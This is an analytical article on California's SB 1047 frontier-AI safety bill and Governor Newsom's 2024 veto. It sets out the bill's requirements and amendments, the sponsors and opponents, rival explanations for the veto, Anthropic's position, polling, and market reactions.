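# Lessons AI safety advocates drew from the SB 1047 fight

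## SB 1047, its veto and the people who drew lessons from it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It was the first bill of its kind to pass a US state legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a month after the legislature's final vote.

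Many of the bill's backers were safety advocates, people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI rather than jobs, bias, copyright or privacy. The legislature passed the bill but the governor vetoed it, and the advocates disagreed about why it had failed. The disagreement affected what to do next, because each explanation implied a different bill and different allies.

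### What the bill required

The duties in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. They also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model.

These developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal if a person did them. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The bill did not cover everyday deepfakes, discrimination or job losses, and some critics criticized it for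 that.

The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and tampering, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The company had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the audit. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within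 72 hours.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer and one of the bill's most detailed defenders, wrote on thezvi that most of the bill came down to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That describes much of the bill fairly but leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, which requires the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances. A court applying it to an AI developer would have looked at the quality of the safety plan, whether the company followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks. No single factor would have settled the matter, so a company that wrote a weak plan and followed it exactly could still have broken the law. A transparency law, by contrast, makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents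 but does not itself set the safety standard.

A developer that violated that duty or the others could have been liable for damages or penalties. Michigan Public (2024) said the bill would have made companies liable for harms caused by their models, which is a little too broad, because the attorney general could sue only if the developer had violated the bill's requirements. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. People who were harmed would have kept any claims they already had under ordinary law.

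Opponents and reporters called the bill's shutdown rule a kill switch. In its final text, the rule required developers to be able to stop training and to shut down every copy of the model they controlled. This limit mattered for open models, which anyone can download and run, because developers were not responsible for shutting down copies on other people's machines.

The bill also included whistleblower protections, identity checks on customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

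### Sponsors, supporters, opponents and votes

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator for San Francisco, introduced the bill. It had three co-sponsors, a term that in Sacramento can mean outside organisations that put their names to a bill and campaign for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which is listed as Economic Security California Action in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The sponsors therefore included groups somewhat outside the field of catastrophic risk, though whether the coalition was broad enough became one of the points in dispute.

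The bill's best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio considered the bill a bare minimum. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) recounts that the AI company Anthropic gave the bill measured support after the legislature adopted some of its amendments. The law would have applied to Anthropic, which argued that serious misuse of AI might be as little as one to three years away.

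Google, Meta, OpenAI and many industry associations opposed the bill. They predicted that regulating how companies build models, rather than the harm people do with them, would slow innovation and cause California to lose its lead. OpenAI added that the federal government should handle national security risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly starting her own AI company, argued that nobody would build on an open model that its maker might have to disable. The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, which answers much of her objection, but not the worry of a business that rents access to a model its maker still runs. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two prominent California Democrats in Congress, also criticised the bill. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too immature to legislate on, and wanted to focus on harms that people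 could already demonstrate.

On 28 August 2024 the state Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, counting the late additions recorded in the California Legislature's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Press accounts such as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* give 41 to 9, probably because reporters took the count when the roll closed, before seven more members on each side added their names. Forty-one is the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat chamber, so the margin was less overwhelming than some coverage suggested. The Senate, where the bill had started, accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August. Later accounts sometimes give the Senate's near-unanimous vote on a stricter version, held months earlier, as the final tally.

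### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of large models, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted a framework that was based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with them.

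The bill partly met that last demand, since a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year from 2027. But the $100 million floor was written into the statute and would have risen only with inflation, so the agency could never have extended the law to a small, cheap model, however dangerous. Newsom's point about size therefore described the bill correctly, but that doesn't settle whether it was a reason to prefer no law at all.

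Newsom conceded a great deal to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, called for safety protocols, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that the state could enforce. He also rejected the view that regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on empirical evidence and science.

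Newsom did not name liability, third-party audits or the shutdown requirement among the objections in his veto message. Advocates who later concluded that those provisions sank the bill may be right, but his message does not support that conclusion.

The same day, his administration announced that it had enlisted outside experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They were Li, a prominent academic critic of the bill; Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing ethics; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group's report later informed SB 53, the transparency law that California adopted in 2025.

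### Why nobody can be sure what killed the bill

The veto was Governor Newsom's decision alone, and the only direct evidence of his reasons is a short letter that he had a strong incentive to word carefully. If the legislature had rejected the bill instead, outsiders could have studied the pattern of votes.

Many supporters did not believe the veto letter. Mowshowitz argued that a lower size threshold, or none, would surely not have made Newsom more likely to sign, since a broader bill would have burdened more companies and drawn more opposition. Weeks earlier Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect", which Mowshowitz took to be a concern for small developers, yet in the letter he faulted the bill for leaving them out. This is a good argument, and it became stronger when Newsom later signed SB 53, which also picks out models mainly by computing power.

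That argument works only against Newsom's stated reason, though. Mowshowitz suggested three other explanations: real worry about innovation, successful industry lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He did not choose among them, and the lesson for advocates depends on which is right. If Newsom sincerely feared for innovation, he might have signed a better-drafted bill, or the same bill with better evidence behind it. If he gave way to lobbying, he needed to feel pressure from the other side. If his presidential ambitions decided it, the timing may have mattered more than anything in the bill.

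There is little evidence for that last motive. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that some people wondered whether Newsom was reluctant to make enemies in a year when both presidential candidates were seeking support in Silicon Valley, but KQED also assumed that his own presidential hopes were on hold. The policy writer Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz could find who took even part of the message at face value. Ball claimed only that Newsom was sincere in promising to regulate AI later, and Ball was right about that.

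Most of the other witnesses had taken part in the fight. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. If so, either the objections came late or Newsom's office had held them back, and neither suggests that it was negotiating towards a signature. But this is only Wiener's account. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety and promised to carry on. Some who gave accounts later did so anonymously, which makes it harder to tell what they were in a position to know. People who campaigned for the bill have reason to prefer explanations in which they made no mistakes, and its opponents would rather attribute the veto to their arguments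 than to their money.

AI safety advocates offered three explanations for SB 1047's failure. The first is that the bill tried to do too much, and a narrower one would have given its opponents and the governor less to object to. The second is that the bill was already a compromise, so its opponents were resisting binding rules of any kind, and further concessions would have achieved little. The third is that safety advocates had too few allies outside their own community to make a veto politically damaging.

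SB 53 is the closest thing to a repeat of the SB 1047 fight. The same senator sent Newsom a less demanding bill, and he signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after negotiations of its own, shows how a different governor and legislature handled similar demands. Further evidence comes from federal attempts to override state AI laws, campaign spending over AI regulation, and the AI incidents of summer 2026.

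## The view that the bill tried to do too much at once

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, had opposed SB 1047 since its text first appeared. The day after the veto, he argued in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the bill was really several bills. He listed parts including developer liability, customer checks at data centres, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower protections and public computing. Ball wrote that only liability had received much public debate. He found it telling that a measure as big as customer checks had barely come up, and concluded that Newsom was wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew".

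Ball advised safety advocates to take up the bill's issues one at a time: whether frontier models should have audits, whether employees who report dangers should have legal protection, and whether companies should have to disclose more. He bet that a serious effort on any one of these would produce something sensible. He also hoped advocates would stay allied with people who, like him, favour technological progress, and not turn to unions and AI ethics campaigners.

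Two weeks later Ball gave a worked example. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed with him about SB 1047, proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Companies would tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and publish their reasons for believing a model won't cause a catastrophe. Whistleblowers would get protections based on those in SB 1047's final text, which both men considered close to ideal. Each measure could be adopted on its own, and none required a regulator to approve a company's safety case.

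### Whether breadth cost the bill support

Ball was roughly right about the debate. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the tech giants had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, though they were vocal about the rest of it. Legislators later took up those protections separately, and according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of an early version of SB 53 that expanded them. But Ball overstated his case, since opponents also argued at length about the shutdown rule, and some attacked the audits.

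A bigger problem with using his argument to explain the veto is that if hardly anyone was arguing about customer checks, whistleblowers or public computing, those parts probably didn't create much of the opposition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) began a letter to Senator Wiener that August with seven complaints that dropping the public computing cluster would not have addressed: the thresholds for coverage, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague drafting, the kill switch and open models.

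Ball's own main objections were similar. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, written before the final vote, he complained that the bill's regulator would lack expertise and be open to political pressure, that the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist, and that its liability rules would make the most advanced open models very hard to release. He also said that each part of the bill deserved separate consideration, but he would still have opposed a bill with only the liability provisions.

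The bill's customer-check requirement is the best evidence that an extra provision reduced support for it. Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about the fight, reported in *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* that the checks worried Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a large seller of cloud computing. Anthropic's safety-minded employees wanted to back the bill, and in Trazzi's account the company took a lukewarm position to try to please both them and Amazon. This is one person's description of private deliberations, but if it is accurate, a provision that the public hardly discussed weakened the support of the one leading developer that was close to endorsing the bill.

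Anthropic drew a lesson much like Ball's. *The case for targeted regulation*, which the company published that autumn, called for rules that were as "surgical" as possible and warned against tying catastrophic risk prevention to burdensome or illogical requirements. Anthropic was positive about SB 1047 overall but said the bill had failed to win over a critical mass of stakeholders. It still did not think disclosure would be enough, because a company could publish a weak safety plan, and it wanted the law to give companies a reason to write good ones.

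Some of the bill's parts were also hard to separate. An auditor needs a safety plan to audit, and California's existing whistleblower law protects only people who report a violation of some law or regulation. Public computing, customer checks and the early rules on cloud pricing were much easier to separate. A California State Senate page on the bill listed the pricing rules alongside a new advisory council on open-source AI. Legislators removed the pricing rules before the final vote, so Ball's criticism fits the bill of February 2024 better than the one Newsom vetoed.

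Newsom's veto message doesn't support this explanation much either, since he didn't complain of too many provisions. Ball's case for dividing the bill is good advice on how legislatures should handle complicated subjects, but a weaker explanation of why this bill failed.

### The Carnegie lessons

Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put more of the blame on early drafting. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), they wrote that SB 1047 became a "lightning rod" partly because its first version contained arguably unnecessary provisions, such as perjury penalties. That version also used unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models.

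The best example is a clause in early versions of the bill that required developers to certify facts about their safety precautions to the state under penalty of perjury. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. That was false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explained, because perjury in California means deliberately stating something you know to be untrue. Andreessen Horowitz largely accepted this, but replied that executives would still have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger.

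Legislators replaced the perjury clause with the state's ordinary civil penalties for lying to the government. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often. If so, the sponsors had given their opponents a chance to talk about prison by including a clause that added almost no safety.

The bill's unfamiliar wording caused similar trouble, although fixing it required a larger concession. An early draft asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. Critics said this meant proving that every possible use was safe, even though the draft said it did not mean full certainty. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, interpreted another new term, "limited duty exemption", as requiring a guarantee against misuse.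 The final bill replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings judged that the new standard was clearer but probably less rigorous.

Impressions of the original bill persisted after it was amended. In Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues' *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), a podcast recorded after the veto, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked whether the bill had effectively banned advanced open models, in part through its kill switch requirement. Ball, a guest, replied that the drafters had removed that requirement for open models. If a law professor who was following the subject could still be unsure, many legislators and founders probably were too.

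Kohler and Klaus wanted both sides to be more explicit about the balance between innovation and safety, and did not conclude that future sponsors should simply ask for less. Opponents should say how severe, likely and imminent they think the harms are, and supporters should say how far they would go in burdening or restricting AI development. This would have been useful in 2024, when much of the argument about the bill's text was really about how quickly AI would become dangerous.

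They also wanted to keep what they called the bill's "trust but verify" approach, which gives companies room to experiment but requires a minimum of transparency and diligence. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that Newsom's expert working group had backed an approach with the same name.

Kohler and Klaus argued that negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, which they thought the debate over liability had missed. They saw SB 1047 as mostly spelling out this existing duty, so they wanted people to argue less about whether to impose liability and more about what careful development looks like. Ball disputed this in an August debate on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. He said that people rarely win negligence cases against software makers and that courts might have treated AI the same way, whereas the bill would have settled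 the matter. Nathan Calvin, whose group co-sponsored the bill, replied that a liability waiver in a software licence binds only the customer who accepts it, and not a third party such as a bank that someone hacks with the help of a model.

Calvin made the stronger argument about waivers, but Ball was right that the bill would have changed companies' legal position. The standard of care already existed, but the bill would have given the attorney general new power to enforce it against AI developers, with penalties tied to training costs. Kohler and Klaus acknowledged that the bill would have broadened the state's authority. Supporters who told companies that little would change were asking them to ignore this enforcement power, which was what the companies feared. Ball particularly feared that an ambitious prosecutor would bring a novel case after a cyberattack, with incomplete evidence of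 what the model had contributed, and that a single judge would set the standard for the country.

Finally, Kohler and Klaus recommended building on the bill's independent audits, which they thought could help standards develop and raise public confidence. Critics objected that audits would lock in best practices before anyone knew what they were. The following year, legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). Following the Carnegie advice on audits would have given sponsors a harder fight than dropping them.

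### Bailey's case for the veto

John Bailey (2024), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, welcomed the veto as a chance for better policy. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, he argued that the bill regulated a general-purpose technology when it should have addressed specific high-risk uses. He compared its liability rules to penalising carmakers for accidents. He also argued that slowing AI development could harm people by delaying progress on drugs and rare diseases. He wanted more research into how models work and greater transparency, and he wanted the industry to educate policymakers before a bill appears instead of lobbying against it afterwards.

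The car comparison supports Bailey's argument less than he suggests, because carmakers do pay when careless design causes an accident, and under SB 1047 developers would likewise have been judged by whether they had taken reasonable care. He gave no estimate of how much the bill would have slowed medical research. Bailey also thought talk of catastrophe was giving way to a more measured conversation. That view has held up poorly, since by September 2026 Wiener was telling Mission Local that the critics who had called such risks science fiction were wrong.

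People who agreed that the bill overreached wanted quite different replacements. Ball thought it had too many provisions, while Bailey thought it regulated the wrong thing. Bailey's alternative of regulating AI by use could easily have reached more companies than SB 1047. Ball feared such rules more than he feared the bill, because they could impose heavy paperwork on ordinary businesses. Anthropic rejected regulation by use for general consumer products, arguing that one chatbot can write code, summarise documents or help with an attack.

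### What open-source developers were right about

Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that many startups build on open models because they can't afford to train their own. After Newsom vetoed the bill, an AI hacker house promptly threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). Trazzi went, and many of the founders he met there were genuinely worried about open source. Guests at a veto party are not a fair sample of founders, but Trazzi also catalogued conflicts of interest among the bill's opponents, so he wasn't inclined to take every objection at face value.

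The founders had a point about Meta, whose Llama models many of them used. Under the final bill, Meta would have remained responsible for modified versions of any Llama model large enough to be covered, unless whoever modified it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Nathan Labenz, who hosted the August debate, pointed out that a fine-tuning job can cost $5 or $100. Nearly every modified copy would therefore have stayed Meta's responsibility, and Meta has no way to see what people do with a model after downloading it.

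Calvin answered that the bill would have required Meta only to take reasonable care, not to guarantee anyone's good behaviour. That is correct, but reasonable care could be a demanding standard for an open model. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model whose safeguards could be removed so easily. Trazzi also concluded that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing open models. Startups would have had no new duties under the bill, but they could have lost free access to the best models.

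Whether that counts against the bill depends on how dangerous those models become. If an open model could help someone build a biological weapon, discouraging its release would be the purpose of the law. Ball accepted much of this. He wrote that if models were that dangerous, something like SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to respond, but he saw no proof in 2024 that they would be. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped write the bill, was also working on a possible technical solution, safeguards that users could not easily remove. Ball said that if they worked, they would make it much clearer what reasonable care required of an open developer, though the early versions seemed to make models slightly less capable.

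Other objections were wrong. The bill imposed developer duties only on those who spent far more on training than small startups and academics could afford, yet critics said it would burden these groups directly. In a letter, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to it. But the same letter quoted the draft's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10²⁵ computing operations, and the firm could name only three existing models that had exceeded it. The firm also argued that many startups had raised more than $100 million, but raising that much is not the same as spending it to train one model.

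The claim that open models would need a kill switch is harder to classify. Trazzi called it false from the start. Brookings was more cautious, because one passage of the June text limited the requirement to copies, modified or not, under the developer's control, while another applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments removed the ambiguity. Fei-Fei Li's objection was therefore a defensible reading of the June text, but people who repeated it about the final bill were mistaken.

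### What a narrower bill should achieve

If this view is right, a narrower bill should draw less opposition and get the governor's signature, but the result depends on what the sponsors cut. If the problem was the number of provisions, removing customer checks and public computing should help a good deal, even with liability still in the bill. If the problem was liability, sponsors could keep several unrelated provisions and still win, provided they dropped the duty of care. SB 53 fits the second explanation better, since Newsom signed it with disclosure rules, whistleblower protections and a public computing plan.

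Narrowing a bill may also do less to reassure small companies than its sponsors expect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their heavier duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reported in 2026 that startups still dispute that this spares them higher compliance costs. Ball came to think that tone had mattered as well as the bill's text. In Hyperdimensional's *One Down, Many to Go* (2024), he stood by his opposition to SB 1047 but regretted having treated safety advocates as enemies. He wondered whether a less combative approach might have changed the outcome, and decided that it probably would not have.

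## The view that the bill was already a compromise

Ball's plan to break the bill into parts assumed that some opponents would have settled for less. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many safety advocates read, saw no sign of such opponents. Borrowing a saying from the socialists, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten in October 2024, "That already was the compromise." He said that the sponsors had already watered the bill down a good deal, and that big technology companies had ignored the concessions, lied about the bill's contents and kept predicting disaster for California. If some hidden group of opponents would have dropped their opposition in return for slightly more concessions, he thought it was up to Ball to find them.

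Alexander attributed the veto to Newsom's friends and donors. He gave most weight to Ron Conway, a billionaire investor who, by his account, had rallied the technology industry against the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom and given $200,000 of his own money. He guessed that something similar applied to two other wealthy opponents, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Y Combinator head Garry Tan. In his view, these people won because they had spent decades building political influence, while safety advocates were new to politics.

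Alexander's story relies on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill, and some of it is guesswork. But there is good evidence that most of these investors opposed the bill. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report on the veto, lists Conway, Tan and Marc Andreessen among its opponents. Their side also had access to the governor. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that Y Combinator had hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom attended in breach of California's COVID rules. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* describes Kinney as a Newsom confidant and Conway as close to both Newsom and Nancy Pelosi.

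None of this shows what anyone asked Newsom to do, or whether he did it because they asked. Alexander admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway cared, since many other people had as much money in AI. Conway had also supported Wiener, so evidently not every politician he backed agreed with him. The case against Hoffman is the weakest, since it rests on little more than a claim that Alexander qualified with "probably".

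Newsom may simply have agreed with the investors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, said he thinks even smart regulations get in the way of moving fast. Gonzalez often disagrees with Newsom about technology, but his behaviour fits her description. He was publicly warning about overregulating AI before the sponsors made their first big round of concessions. Alexander also expected nothing from the expert group Newsom set up after the veto. That was too cynical, because the group's report fed into SB 53.

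### What the sponsors gave up

Wiener made two large sets of amendments after the Senate first passed the bill. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the June amendments, and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the August ones.

| When | Change | Complaint it answered |
|---|---|---|
| June | The bill covers only models that cost over $100 million to train, and no longer those of merely similar performance | Small developers would come under the law as computing got cheaper |
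| June | Anyone who fine-tunes a model with more than 25 percent of its original computing power takes over responsibility for it | Developers would answer for models that other people had largely remade |
| June | Developers must be able to shut down only the copies they control | Nobody can recall an open model |
| August | An existing state agency takes over the main duties of a planned Frontier Model Division | A new regulator would add too much bureaucracy |
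| August | Civil penalties apply only after harm or when a threat is imminent | The state could punish companies prematurely |
| August | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Developers cannot foresee every harm |
| August | Anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no duties | Small open-source developers could still come under the law |

Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Companies would have to publish their safety plans, with redactions, and the state would write binding rules for auditors instead of just guidance. But overall, the changes weakened the bill. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the final bill's value was mainly symbolic.

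In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the $100 million floor was the most damaging of the June changes. Estimates at the time put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $70 million to $110 million. As computing got cheaper, developers would be able to train increasingly powerful models for less than $100 million without being covered by the law. He expected little practical loss, because the leading companies would soon be spending far more than that. In return, nobody could still reasonably claim that the bill threatened academics or small businesses. He ended by asking which opponents would now admit that the bill was narrower and tone down their rhetoric.

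A few opponents acknowledged the amendments but still objected to the bill. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener and the Assembly for the added flexibility and clarity, but said that substantial problems remained with the bill's underlying structure. In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, opponents accepted that the sponsors had amended the bill in good faith but still wanted a veto because the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse". Any amendment that met that objection would have turned SB 1047 into a different bill.

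The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) barely acknowledged the changes. In a letter to Newsom dated 6 September, its coalition still complained of "unrealistic guarantees", kill switches and liability "regardless of culpability". The final text did not support the complaints about guarantees or culpability. The coalition also complained, accurately, about customer checks, which had stayed in the bill.

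The Senate votes lend some support to Alexander's view. According to Lovely, an early version passed by 32 votes to 1. Alexander gives the vote on the final version as 29 to 9, so opposition grew even as amendments narrowed the bill. Increased lobbying probably explains much of that growth. Misconceptions about earlier drafts also persisted, and Brookings noted that misrepresentations of the text had influenced the final amendments.

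The concessions may still have kept the bill alive, since nobody can know whether the Assembly would have passed the June text. But they did not make the main opponents supportive, or even neutral.

### Anthropic's price

Anthropic is the best test of whether concessions could win anyone over, because the company put its conditions in writing. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some of them.

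Anthropic wanted a law based on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, and the state could punish them for lying about it but would not dictate its contents. If a catastrophe followed and a poor plan had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic therefore argued that a state agency with no experience building AI models might be wrong about what prevents a disaster. It also thought that much of the opposition came from provisions outside this "safety core", and predicted that removing them could broaden support.

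Legislators gave Anthropic a good part of what it wanted. They dropped the new agency, the perjury clause and the pricing rules, and narrowed penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. They kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Wiener told ITPro (*Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down'*) that he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" amendments, though not everything the company requested.

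In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new bill halfway between the original and its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Alexander counted the letter as support, which is a generous reading. Amodei still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that badly run audits would miss the main safety issues. He also blamed part of the opposition on the sponsors, who he said had underrated the danger of unnecessary burdens until very late.

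Safety advocates still argue about whether Anthropic helped. Its critics say that it lobbied to gut the bill and behaved better than its competitors only because its own staff pushed it to. Its defenders say that the original, stronger bill had no chance of becoming law, that Anthropic tried to give it some chance by weakening it, and that Newsom vetoed it anyway.

Anthropic's prediction did poorly. The most prominent convert to the amended bill was Anthropic itself, and it was only partly won over. Elon Musk endorsed the bill a few days later, after a conversation with Dan Hendrycks, and nothing suggests that the amendments persuaded him. But the critics need to show that the July bill could have reached Newsom's desk and that he would have signed it. The second part is very hard to believe, because he vetoed a weaker bill that Anthropic cautiously approved of, and Anthropic had opposed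 the July version. If Anthropic did harm, it more likely did so by withholding firm support than by asking for amendments.

### What the polls measured

Both sides claimed public support. Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters in August and found 28 percent for the bill, 46 percent against and 26 percent neutral, a result the Chamber of Commerce promoted. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the full question. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make small startups "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people feared companies would leave. Even with this wording, less than half opposed the bill, and those who did were mostly rejecting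 a different law from the one proposed, because the bill's developer duties did not apply to small startups.

Polls by the bill's supporters leaned the other way, though less crudely. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against in its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Two more AIPI polls in August found 65 and then 70 percent in favour. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, reported support from 80 percent of voters nationally and, in an earlier survey, 77 percent of Californians.

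Two opponents in the debate, AIPI director Daniel Colson and Dean Ball, designed the most trustworthy poll together. They agreed on wording that gave the case for each side and surveyed 1,018 likely voters in mid-September. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were in favour. The poll shows that Californians leaned towards the bill once it had been explained to them.

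The poll result does not show how much respondents cared about the bill. When the same poll named prominent supporters and critics and summarised their arguments, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. Although the question was somewhat different, the drop in the lead from 37 points to 15 suggests that many people did not hold their opinion strongly. AIPI itself acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues.

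A governor has reason to care about voters who will act on their opinion. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters, 620 support a bill and 250 oppose it. If 1 percent of the supporters would turn against him for a veto, he loses about six votes by vetoing. If 3 percent of the opponents would turn against him for signing, he loses seven or eight votes by signing, so signing is riskier even though most voters support the bill. These rates are invented, but small differences in intensity can outweigh a large majority. Opponents with money matter even more because they can fund campaigns. Term limits also prevented Newsom from running for governor again.

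*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reports that supporters made over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and that more than 7,000 people signed a petition. The sponsors did well to get that response on an obscure subject, but it was too small to worry the governor of a state with some 39 million people. Alexander was right that the public was on his side, but if he thought this made the veto hard to explain without pointing to donors, he was mistaken.

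### The stock-market test

Alexander also tested the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the AI industry. The day before the veto, prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 percent. If investors expected it to do serious damage, share prices should already have reflected a third of that damage, and the veto should have lifted them by about that much. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, and when trading resumed, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5 percent on average, as did the NASDAQ as a whole.

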